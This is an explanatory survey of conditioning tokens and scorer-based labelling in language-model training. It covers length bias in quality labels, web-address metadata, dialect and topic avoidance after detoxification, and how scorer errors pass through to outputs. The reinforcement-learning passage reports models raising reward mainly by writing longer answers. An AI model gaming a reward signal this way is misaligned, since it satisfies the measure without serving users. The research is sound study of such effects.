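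In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 37,120 answers with ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They added four attributes from an older collection, Open Assistant: quality, creativity, humor and toxicity. They then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on the Open Assistant conversations with different sets of labels. When generating answers, they normally requested 0 for creativity, humor and toxicity and 4 for everything else. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 on the MT Bench benchmark.

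| Labels used | Average answer (characters) | MT Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 6.29 |
| Open Assistant's four | 825 | 6.90 |
| All except verbosity | 1,022 | 7.07 |
| All nine | 1,193 | 7.54 |

The model with Open Assistant's four labels had no label for length, yet its answers were 37% longer than those of the model without labels. Requesting quality therefore also produced longer answers, though the zeros for creativity and humor may have contributed. Adding helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity made the answers longer again. The last model's answers were 589 characters longer than the first model's, and the verbosity label accounts for only 171 of those characters.

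Some of this extra length may have been useful. Twelve volunteers who compared answers without knowing their source preferred the model with all nine labels to Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of comparisons. Llama 2 Chat's answers were longer, at 1,351 characters, so length alone can't explain the volunteers' choices. Comparing the 825-character answers with versions cut to 604 characters would show how much of the extra length under the quality label was spurious, but nobody did this.

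Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, labelled answers by the model that wrote them, without rating each answer individually. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online, about 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. Every turn begins with the name of the source model, and the finished model always answers users under the GPT-4 label. The researchers also gave the GPT-4 conversations a higher reward, which increased their weight in training.

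Their formula for the ideal model shows what that reward can achieve. For prompt x, answer y and source c, it is

p(y | x, c) ∝ p_data(y | x, c) × exp(r_c / β)

where r_c is the reward for the source and β is a constant. Since every answer from the same source has the same reward, the last factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. A perfect learner given the GPT-4 label therefore writes what GPT-4 wrote in these conversations, including its mistakes, headings and usual length. The reward affects how much training effort goes into each source, but cannot separate good GPT-4 answers from poor ones.

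The model did well for its size, with a win rate of 89.5% against an older OpenAI model on one benchmark. But the main judges were language models, including GPT-4, which may have favored text that resembled its own. The researchers checked for this with two other judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Using a judge from another company removes any preference GPT-4 has for its own writing, but the new judge may still favor long or well-formatted answers.

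Some methods apply the label repeatedly. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) had a model write continuations, sorted them by reward into five equal groups, and trained the model with a different token for each group. It then generated new text with the top group's token, added it to the pool and sorted again. This reduced the average worst-case toxicity over 25 continuations from 0.527 to 0.196. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) also conditions a model on judgments of quality during fine-tuning.

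Repeated rounds of training could make a length bias worse. A perfect learner trained once on a fixed set of texts only matches the average length of the positively labeled ones. In Quark, each round adds text that the model wrote when given the top token. If the scorer favors longer text, the next top group will be longer than the last, and the average can keep rising until the penalty for departing from the original model stops it. Lu and colleagues used scorers for toxicity, sentiment and repetition, so their experiments don't test this with a reward model that favors long answers.

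For such reward models, the best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model directly to raise its reward. Singhal and colleagues compared answers before and after this training:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

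The last row compares only answers of about the same length. On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The researchers also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting models to the starting model about as often as they preferred the models trained on the real reward. On WebGPT, for example, the rates were 56% and 58%.

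The judges weren't simply choosing the longer text. When the researchers drew eight answers from the original WebGPT model and kept the longest, the win rate was 48%, although these answers were longer than those from the model trained on length. Training for length apparently also made the answers more descriptive. These figures are evidence that common reward models favor length, but a token should increase length less, because ordinary conditional training has no mechanism to make answers longer than the best-labeled texts.

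### What a web address carries

Style and source are harder to measure than length, but experiments that use web addresses as conditioning tokens show that they can be quite informative. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

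The researchers then repeated the toxicity test of Korbak and colleagues, using the same classifier and the same number and length of samples. Starting each sample with en.wikipedia.org reduced toxicity several-fold compared with ordinary generation, although no label in training mentioned toxicity. Wikipedia articles contain few insults, and the model learned this along with their other features. The address also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model's text, but by less, presumably because web pages mention addresses in their text.

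A low-toxicity token should also make a model's text more like Wikipedia's, but this effect may be much weaker than the effect of a Wikipedia address on toxicity. Suppose a scorer flags 6% of all pages and 1% of Wikipedia pages. The Wikipedia address then makes flagged text six times rarer, while the low-toxicity token makes Wikipedia text only 5% more common (0.99 / 0.94 = 1.05). A quality token for the top few percent of pages could have a much stronger effect.

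Addresses can also affect how well a model answers questions. On a test of common sense, Gao and colleagues found that their model got 54.7% right without an address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com could also improve scores, because the model could read the words in them.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) includes an example in which topic and style change together. A model continued the words "Paris is known for" after three different web addresses. It wrote about medical discoveries after the address of a medical news site, gave a short list of facts about the city after that of the New York Times, and wrote chattily about food, fashion and nightlife after Reddit's. The researchers had amplified the effect of the address with classifier-free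 guidance, so an address alone would probably change the text less. A developer who used the newspaper's address only to get its accuracy would also get its subjects and style.

### How much a coarse quality token carries

Comparisons between web addresses and quality scores suggest that a coarse score gives a model fairly little information. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that full web addresses sped up training, while whole-number quality scores and labels for topic and format did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues later compared coarse and fine scores in the same setting.

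However, the addresses helped noticeably only when each test question came with five worked examples. The average score then rose from 46.7 to 47.8, but the gain almost disappeared without examples. The researchers also failed to reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' two-stage method, perhaps because they used different data and tests. When they put a quality score next to the address, the average fell to 46.1, below that of the model with no labels.

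Later work by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues showed that finer labels do speed up training. Quality scores given to a tenth of a point had this effect, as did free-form descriptions of topic and format, but labels from a fixed list of 576 combinations did not. Using the fine score and the web address together sped up early training, but the final model was about as good as one trained without labels.

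One possible explanation is that a coarse label contains little information. Castillo and colleagues' formula implies that a label can't reduce the loss on a text by more than the label's entropy. That limits a two-way token to one bit for a whole document, or a third of a bit if 94% of documents get the positive token. A token with three quality levels carries at most 1.6 bits, whereas the name of a site that supplies one page in 400 gives 8.6 bits about each of its pages.

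The amount of information in a label can't explain all the results on its own. The 576 topic and format labels can hold up to 9.2 bits, but they gave no speedup. The fine quality score has roughly 25 levels, so it holds at most 4.6 bits, yet it did give a speedup. It may matter more whether a label adds something that the text doesn't soon reveal. A page's first sentence usually reveals its general topic but may show little about the quality of what follows.

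Two other experiments suggest that models use addresses mainly to group similar pages. Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string that was the same for all pages from a site, and the gain in training was just as large. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict a document's author and quality from a model's internal activity. The classifiers were more accurate for a model trained with addresses than for an ordinary model, so the model had learned to represent writing style and quality better, although addresses contain no description of either.

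The results of Cui and colleagues suggest that a coarse label can still change output a great deal when a user supplies it. A token for the top fifth of documents contains only 0.72 bits, but it can make a feature up to five times as common. The token doesn't indicate why a document was in the top fifth. Some documents may be there for their accuracy and others for their length or polish, but all of them get the same token. A finer score wouldn't solve this if it rose with length, because the highest score would then go to even longer texts.

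### Separate tokens for separate attributes

One remedy is to label the correlate as well. If each text has one token for quality and another for length, the model learns the distribution of text given both. A user can then set length separately from quality, for example by asking for a good short answer.

SteerLM gives verbosity its own label. When Wang, Dong and colleagues raised it from low to high, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters, compared with 604 for the model without labels. Separate labels can also keep style apart from substance. When the researchers removed the correctness label, the reading level of the answers rose from grade 8.7 to grade 9.0, but the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.561 to 0.547. The remaining labels seem to have stood more for sounding expert.

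A separate verbosity label is useful only if someone sets it sensibly. SteerLM's standard settings put verbosity at the maximum, while the average verbosity rating in the human data was 1.5 out of 4. Its answers are therefore long partly because its developers chose that setting, and users who want shorter answers can lower it.

The number of combinations is a bigger problem. Five attributes with five levels each give 3,125 combinations, and all nine attributes give nearly two million. Most will be rare or missing in a collection of tens of thousands of conversations. There may be almost no answers rated 4 for complexity and 0 for verbosity, so the model has to extrapolate to produce one. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original SteerLM does nothing to enforce the requested ratings. A revised version samples several answers from the trained model and trains it further toward those that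 fit the request.

Developers can also label only the correlates they have thought of. A verbosity label, for example, won't correct a preference for bulleted lists. And a model trained with two labels can do worse than a model trained with either one alone, as in the experiment with addresses and coarse quality scores.

### A separate threshold for each length

The other remedy changes how labels are assigned. Developers sort texts into bands by length and set a threshold for each band so that the same share of texts in every band gets the positive token. P(good | length) is then constant across bands, so every band has an enrichment ratio of 1.

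Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 answers. With a single threshold, 10% of the short answers pass, 30% of the medium ones and 60% of the long ones. That makes 2,600 positive labels, or 26% of the total. To keep the same total, developers set a separate threshold for each length band so that 26% of the answers in it pass.

| Length | Answers | Positive, single threshold | Enrichment ratio | Positive, banded thresholds | Enrichment ratio |
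|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5,000 | 500 | 0.38 | 1,300 | 1 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 900 | 1.15 | 780 | 1 |
| Long | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2.31 | 520 | 1 |

Under the single threshold, long answers make up 46% of the positive examples but only 20% of all answers. Banding reduces their share of the positive examples to 20%.

Whether this improves the labels depends on how many answers of each length are actually good. The following table shows how many bad answers get the positive token in three cases, if the reward model ranks answers of similar length correctly and 2,600 answers are good in total. In each case, an equal number of good answers get the negative token.

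| Really good: short, medium, long | Errors with a single threshold | Errors with banded thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 26%, 26%, 26% | 800 | 0 |
| 20%, 28%, 38% | 500 | 300 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0 | 800 |

If length has nothing to do with quality, banding corrects every error. If the reward model was right, banding creates 800 errors, and almost a third of the positive examples are bad. The model would then learn to give short answers to questions that need long ones. If long answers are better on average but the reward model exaggerates the difference, banding reduces the number of errors but doesn't eliminate them. Developers could do better by having people check a sample from each band and setting each band's threshold to match the share of good answers they find. This works only if the people judge content rather than length.

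The middle case is probably the most common for helpfulness. In the ratings that Wang, Dong and colleagues collected, verbosity had a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness, compared with 0.85 for correctness. The ratings can't show how much of that 0.26 reflects useful detail and how much the raters' own bias.

Singhal and colleagues did something similar with their reward models' training data, balancing the pairs so that the better answer was the longer one half the time. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the model's accuracy at predicting held-out human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, it fell from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, accuracy also fell, and most of the correlation remained. Part of the lost accuracy may have come from predicting the raters' preference for length, which developers would want to remove. But the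 WebGPT result also suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length. Banding can't help much with such a model, because its ranking within each band would be close to random.

Banded thresholds work especially badly for rules that allow no faults. In the personal information example above, 64% of all sentences get the positive token, but only 45% of 40-word sentences are free of detected items. To give the token to 64% of the 40-word sentences, developers would have to include some that contain names or telephone numbers, and these would make up nearly a third of the long positive examples. Developers can balance the lengths more safely by leaving some of the clean short sentences untagged. If they tag 55% of the clean 10-word sentences, 67% of the clean 20-word ones and all of the clean 40-word ones, then 45% of each length gets the positive token and no sentence gets a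 false label. However, the model sees fewer positive examples.

Finally, bands that balance a whole corpus may not balance the answers to any particular kind of question. Suppose most short answers respond to factual questions, which the reward model scores highly, and most long ones respond to essay requests, which it scores lower. The overall pass rates could then be equal at every length even though the reward model scores the longer answer to each question higher. Since users nearly always supply a prompt, developers would need to set the bands separately for each type of request, with enough examples of each type to choose a reliable threshold.

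## Avoidance of topics and dialects

*Topic avoidance* is when a model given the positive token writes less about a subject, or drops it partway through, even though it could cover the subject and still keep the intended attribute. A model can avoid a dialect in the same way. Readers are unlikely to notice that a model rarely writes about certain people, whereas they can see that an answer is too long.

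A model that avoids a topic responds to a harmless request by writing about something else. This differs from refusing a harmful request, where the user can see that the model has declined. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) mentions an intermediate case, in which Microsoft's chatbot Zo could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

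Xu and colleagues took GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model, and made it less toxic in four ways:

- further training on non-toxic comments
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it writes
- GeDi, which uses a second, smaller language model to change the probability of each token
- output filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic

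All four relied on the same collection of online comments, which people had labeled as toxic or non-toxic.

The researchers then measured how well the models predicted harmless tweets. Some were in African-American English, a variety many African Americans use, with its own grammar in which "he running" can mean "he is running". Each had a counterpart with the same meaning in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. Another 1,000 tweets contained identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

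The measure was perplexity, which is e^loss. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and for a single text it is the average of −log p(next token) over its tokens. Loss and perplexity are both low when the model gives the real text a high probability. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets with identity terms. The difference compounds with every token, so at these average rates, the probability of a ten-token text falls by a factor about 1,300 times larger if the text has an identity term than if it is in White-aligned English.

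A perfectly learned token would slightly lower perplexity on accepted text rather than raise it, because it makes every text that the scorer accepts more probable. If perplexity on harmless text rises, the scorer may be flagging some of that text, the model may have learned the label badly, or the steering may be too strong. Xu and colleagues add another explanation, that the models learned toxicity from comments but were tested on tweets. This mismatch could explain some of the rise on all tweets, and also some of the gap between dialects if the comments contained little African-American English.

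People noticed the effect too. The researchers gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and had three crowdworkers compare each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but after prompts in African-American English, all four were also more likely than GPT-2 to change the subject. Raters preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often after these prompts as after prompts in White-aligned English. With 50 prompts per dialect, the differences between individual methods are uncertain. The raters may also have misjudged fluency and style in a dialect they didn't know, though this should matter less for judging whether a text stays on topic.

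### GeDi as a test of conditioning tokens

GeDi is the closest of the four methods to a conditioning token, because its small model learns from text marked with two such tokens. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, call them control codes, one for the desired class of text and one for the undesired class. The small model computes how probable a text is under each code, and Bayes' rule converts the two results into the probability that the text is good:

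P(good | text) = P(good) p(text | good) / [P(good) p(text | good) + P(bad) p(text | bad)]

The program does this for every possible next token. It then steers the large model with the classifier-free guidance rule, using ω instead of γ as the strength.

Krause and colleagues also generated text directly with the small model, and it turned prompts into movie reviews, as would be expected if both codes had appeared only on movie reviews. GeDi's formula avoids this problem because a feature equally common under both codes cancels out. In principle, GeDi therefore steers a model away only from features more common in toxic text than in non-toxic text.

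Dialect appears to be one of these features. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased the steering strength ω, the ratio rose to almost 400.

An ordinary token should have a much weaker effect than GeDi's steering. GeDi's default strength is 30, which made perplexity almost infinite, so the researchers used 0.3 when they compared it with the other methods. The crowdworkers presumably read text written at the default strength. In the earlier identity-group example, an ordinary token lowers the share of documents that mention the group from 5% to 4.2%, while steering at strength 30 would lower it to 0.03%.

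Some of the damage may also occur because the small model predicts African-American English badly, which would make its toxicity estimates erratic. In one example, GeDi continued a prompt in that dialect with near-nonsense, but continued a White-aligned English version of the prompt with an ordinary clause.

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labeled data rather than to any one method, and predict that conditional models such as CTRL will probably show it too.

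### Coverage after filtering

A filter and a document token that use the same scorer and threshold make the same features rarer, so experiments with filtered training data indirectly test the prediction. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web pages. They removed documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. These thresholds left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

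The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.90 on those most likely to be. Welbl and colleagues also measured the loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups and on tweets in the two dialects. Filtering raised the loss on all of these texts, but most on those about or by marginalized groups.

- The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss was higher for the women.
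- Sentences about Hispanic Americans had a lower loss than sentences about European Americans before filtering (3.46 compared with 3.68), yet their loss rose the most of any ethnic group.
- Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 compared with 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

The first two results are the most informative, because the filter created a disadvantage that the original model did not have.

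Strict thresholds may make such biases worse. Perspective's developers have tried to correct its bias, but Welbl and colleagues note that they focus on high scores, since content moderators usually use thresholds of around 0.7 to 0.9. A threshold of 0.05 sorts text by small differences among low scores, where the correction may not help. Developers who want a very clean positive token will be tempted to set such thresholds. The bias also appeared in the output. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", and human raters judged most of the highest-scoring continuations harmless.

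Loss can also hide a great deal of topic avoidance. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit for filters that act on a model's output. If the filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can't rise by more than

−(1/n) log ε

Suppose a filter lets through only 1% of biographies of women. The model may then almost never write one, but its average loss per token on a 100-token biography rises by at most 0.046, because the drop in probability is spread over all 100 tokens. This rise is about a quarter of the increase that strict filtering caused on the least toxic documents. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of avoidance, but a small gap is only weak evidence against it.

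### Misjudged dialects and targeted groups

Xu and colleagues give two reasons why text by or about minorities is labeled toxic more often. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. And abusive writers often target minorities, so the names of these groups are common in abusive text.

Both produce the same enrichment ratio, but they affect harmless text differently. In the earlier corpus of 100,000 documents, the scorer flags 1,000 of the 5,000 that mention an identity group.

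| | All flagged mentions are abusive | Only 250 flagged mentions are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents that mention the group | 4,000 | 4,750 |
| Of these, documents with the positive token | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless mentions, share of the corpus | 4.0% | 4.75% |
| Harmless mentions, share under the positive token | 4.2% | 4.2% |

In the first case, the positive token removes only abuse, and harmless text about the group becomes slightly more common. In the second case, the token makes harmless text about the group rarer. Without strong guidance, only the second case is topic avoidance that should worry developers. Strong guidance suppresses harmless mentions in both cases.

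A classifier trained on comments in which "gay" often appears in insults may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. It will then flag harmless sentences that contain the word, even if people labeled every training comment correctly. Adding harmless comments with the word to the training data might fix this, but more careful labeling would not. For dialect, the more direct remedy is to use annotators who know it.

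### Does it help that the model still sees the text?

Supporters of tokens can reply that a token leaves text in the training data, whereas a filter deletes it. A model trained with tokens still learns about the people and dialects that the scorer flags too often, so it should be less affected than a model trained on filtered data.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches directly in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They put sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post." in front of 2,000-token samples of training text. In 90% of cases, they labeled samples with a Perspective score below 0.1 as non-toxic and samples scoring at least 0.5 as toxic. They left all other text unlabeled. For the filtered models, they replaced every sample scoring at least 0.5 with a non-toxic one.

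They then drew 25 continuations of each test prompt and checked whether any was toxic. Across models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the non-toxic label cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation by 61%, compared with 17% for filtering. Some of the label's advantage may come from a stricter threshold, since only text that scored below 0.1 got the label, while the filter kept everything below 0.5. The stricter threshold should also cause more topic avoidance, because a harmless sample about a minority that scores 0.3 passes the filter but doesn't get the non-toxic label.

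The evidence that labels preserve knowledge is mixed. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested whether models could recognize offensive text. Relative to ordinary models, scores rose by 1.3% with labels and 2.5% with filtering. At 8.3 billion parameters, labels did slightly better, with a gain of 12.7% compared with 11.5% for filtering. The clearest loss of knowledge came when the researchers removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, which lowered the score by 8%.

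Even when a model keeps the knowledge, the positive token prompts it to write like the text that passed, which has the same skew as a filtered corpus. Users can avoid the skew by leaving out the token, but in these experiments that also removed most of the reduction in toxicity.

The model may still do better than this argument suggests when a prompt fixes the topic. Prabhumoye and colleagues give one chosen example, a prompt that begins a sweeping claim about African Americans. The ordinary model completed it with a racist stereotype, while the model with the non-toxic label stayed on the subject and wrote about equal treatment in voting. The researchers did not measure dialect or topic, but they do list Perspective's bias against marginalized groups as a limitation of their method.

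Labels on single sentences preserve topics better than labels on whole documents, but they help less with dialect, which can affect the label of every sentence. Suppose a writer using African-American English would stay in it for the next sentence 80% of the time, and the scorer flags 40% of sentences in that dialect and 6% of others. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would stay in the dialect 72% of the time when given the positive token. The same drop, from 80% to 72%, would recur at each new sentence that begins with the token.

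### Labels and training data in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mainly examined the scorers and the data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 public training corpora for African-American English. One of these is C4, whose developers removed every page containing a word from a block list. The researchers counted documents with and without the block list applied, so their figures give a real enrichment ratio for a label that means "contains no blocked word".

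| | Before the block list | Pages that pass | Pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | about 30 million |
| Classified as African-American English | 447,032 | 280,604 | 166,428 |
| Share of documents | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.55% |
| Enrichment ratio | 1 | 0.68 | about 5 |

With this rule, the positive token would make the dialect about a third rarer, and the negative token about five times as common. The ratio is approximate because the program that detected the dialect makes many mistakes. Three annotators who speak African-American English found its features in fewer than half of the C4 texts they checked. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers.

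The list also changed the mix of grammatical features in the remaining text. The construction in "he running" had been the most common feature but became far less common. Even when a model trained on such labels writes in the dialect, it may write a version unlike most speakers' own speech.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text in the two dialects. Thirteen were more likely to remove African-American English than the other dialect, so a quality token may carry this bias even if its developers never score toxicity. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text. Within African-American English, most filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversation than song lyrics and tweets.

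Some measured effects are small. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) counted how many mentions of named people seven filters removed from web pages. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. A list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Some of this gap reflects real differences in content, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters and word lists removed. A positive token based on one of these scorers would hardly change how often the model mentions women, though the negative token could change it much more.

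Quality filters had a larger effect in the opposite direction. One that favored pages resembling those linked in popular Reddit posts removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. The corresponding quality token would make Western women about 15% more common among the people mentioned. So which groups a "good" label disadvantages depends on the scorer.

The most recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, covers training-data filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen the prompts and output of other models. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people as unsafe, compared with 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Meta's Llama Guard, the rates were 38.1% and 21.5%. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender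 people, because it contains no words associated with them.

In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not an ordinary error rate. It does suggest that much of the text these scorers reject in disputed cases is harmless.

Reward models, which could label text for a token meant to represent helpfulness, show a less consistent bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a program to translate pairs of answers into African-American English and scored both versions with 17 reward models. The models' agreement with the original preferences was four percentage points lower on average for the translated pairs. All 17 gave higher scores to the White-aligned versions, even when the prompt was in African-American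 English.

However, the program's translations can sound unnatural, and a reward model may penalize awkward text in any dialect. On pairs written by people, six of the models favored White-aligned English, nine favored African-American English, and two had no clear preference. These pairs were mostly tweets without prompts, unlike the answers that reward models usually score, so neither test establishes how a quality token would behave.

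It is also unclear how often speakers of African-American English want a model to use the dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a survey in which speakers rated a chatbot that wrote in it as less trustworthy than one that wrote in standard English. Developers may therefore be content for the positive token to produce answers in standard English. But a model still shouldn't change the subject or give a worse answer because the question was in another dialect.

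## Errors passed from labelers and reward models to the token

A conditioning token passes on its scorer's mistakes along with its correct judgments. For example, a toxicity classifier that treats the word "gay" as a sign of abuse introduces an error before any text gets a token. The error affects what the model later writes, and the final evaluation may not reveal it.

### From the annotator to the evaluation

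In the toxicity task of Korbak and colleagues, an error can enter or pass through at five steps:

1. Annotators judged whether online comments were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.
2. The classifier Detoxify learned to predict their judgments.
3. A program compared Detoxify's score for each training sentence with the threshold and assigned a token.
4. The language model learned to write the kind of text that followed each token.
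5. Detoxify scored samples that the model wrote under the positive token.

One annotator's mistake does little harm if others judge similar comments correctly, because the classifier learns from many judgments. But if most annotators make the same mistake, such as taking an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness, the classifier learns it as a rule and applies it to millions of sentences that no annotator has seen.

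The threshold can turn a small error into a wrong label. In this task it is so strict that overestimating a sentence's probability of being toxic by a tenth of a percentage point is enough to mislabel it. The model receives only the token, which is the same for a sentence that barely missed the threshold as for a violent threat.

Detoxify was trained on short comments, so Korbak and colleagues split their training documents into sentences before scoring them. They did not split the model's samples, which could be 128 tokens long. Even a single scorer may therefore make somewhat different errors when labeling training text than when grading samples.

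### When the training scorer grades the output

Evaluating a model with the scorer used in training can't reveal that scorer's errors. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 sentences are toxic, and the scorer flags 80% of the toxic sentences and 4% of the harmless ones. A perfect learner given the positive token then writes only the kinds of sentences the scorer didn't flag.

| | All sentences | Under the positive token |
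|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the training scorer | 7.8% | 0% |
| Harmless but flagged | 3.8% | 0% |
| Really toxic | 5.0% | 1.1% |

The scorer no longer detects the problem, but nearly half of the measured improvement comes from the loss of harmless sentences, which the scorer counts as a success. It also gives a passing score to the toxic sentences it missed the first time.

A second scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Welbl and colleagues filtered their models' output with their own classifier so that Perspective API would not both filter and grade the same text. But they trained their classifier on Civil Comments, a set of annotated comments also used to train Detoxify. If developers assigned tokens with one of these two classifiers and graded the output with the other, both could repeat the same annotators' mistakes.

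Large language models can also share errors. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Each model agreed with the human labels on 70% to 74% of the summaries. If two such models made unrelated errors, they would agree about 60% of the time, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, which would make this agreement less worrying, but a second model's approval still adds much less evidence than it appears to.

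Gehrmann recommends using different scorers for training and evaluation. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human ratings are the most direct check, although people also disagree.

### What human raters found after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human ratings for several methods of making a language model less toxic. For each method, they selected 300 continuations of web text, including extra high-scoring ones to have enough of them to study. At least three of their 49 annotators judged each continuation on whether it added to the toxicity of its prompt.

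The annotators' agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They chose "not sure" only about 1% of the time, so their disagreement came mostly from different views rather than indecision. Earlier studies of toxicity found similar agreement. A classifier trained on such judgments has no single correct standard to learn.

On average, detoxification methods that lowered Perspective's scores also lowered human toxicity ratings. For the original model, people were more likely to call a continuation toxic if Perspective gave it a high score.

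Perspective's scores became much less reliable after strong detoxification. Among continuations scored above 0.75, human raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied. The gap grew with stronger or combined methods, until most of the high-scoring continuations were false alarms. Terms for identity groups were especially common among these. For example, the word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of one filtered model's high-scoring continuations.

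The share of a toxicity scorer's flags that are false depends partly on the base rate of toxic text. Suppose a model writes 10,000 continuations, of which 500 are toxic, and the scorer flags 60% of the toxic ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 395 continuations, and 95 of them, or 24%, are harmless. If detoxification reduces the toxic continuations to 50 and the scorer's error rates stay the same, it flags about 130, and 77% are harmless.

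When most of the text flagged as toxic is harmless, a lower toxicity score may no longer mean less toxic text. For non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would score above 0.5 fell from 44% to 1% when Welbl and colleagues combined all their methods. They say it is unclear whether further reductions would make the text less toxic to human readers. If developers tighten a positive token's threshold to improve such a score, most of the text they remove may therefore be harmless.

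Perspective's scores also showed a toxicity gap between dialects that human raters did not see. The researchers prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets in African-American English and White-aligned English. Based on Perspective's scores, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 22% for African-American English and 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference within the margin of error.

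Cutting off a continuation after a fixed number of tokens can also cause false alarms, because the remaining start of an innocent word may look like an obscenity. Welbl and colleagues used longer samples and removed unfinished sentences before people rated the samples. The scores of longer samples agreed better with those ratings.

### How choosing high scores selects errors

A scorer that is right on average can still be wrong on average about the texts it rates highest. Suppose each text has a true quality q and the scorer adds an error e:

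score = q + e

Let q and e be independent, each following a bell curve around zero, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.5 for error. Their variances are 1 and 0.25, so the variance of the score is 1.25. Among texts with a given score s, the averages are

quality = s × 1 / 1.25 = 0.8s

error = s × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2s

On average, 20% of any above-average score is error. If a user requests a score of +3, a perfect learner writes text with an average quality of +2.4 and an average error of +0.6. The error averages zero over all texts, but texts with positive error are more likely to reach a high score.

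The same applies to a positive token with a threshold, since the error share is 20% at every score.

| Share of texts with the positive token | Average score | Average quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Best 20% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Best 1% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

A stricter threshold therefore still improves quality under these assumptions, but by less than the score suggests.

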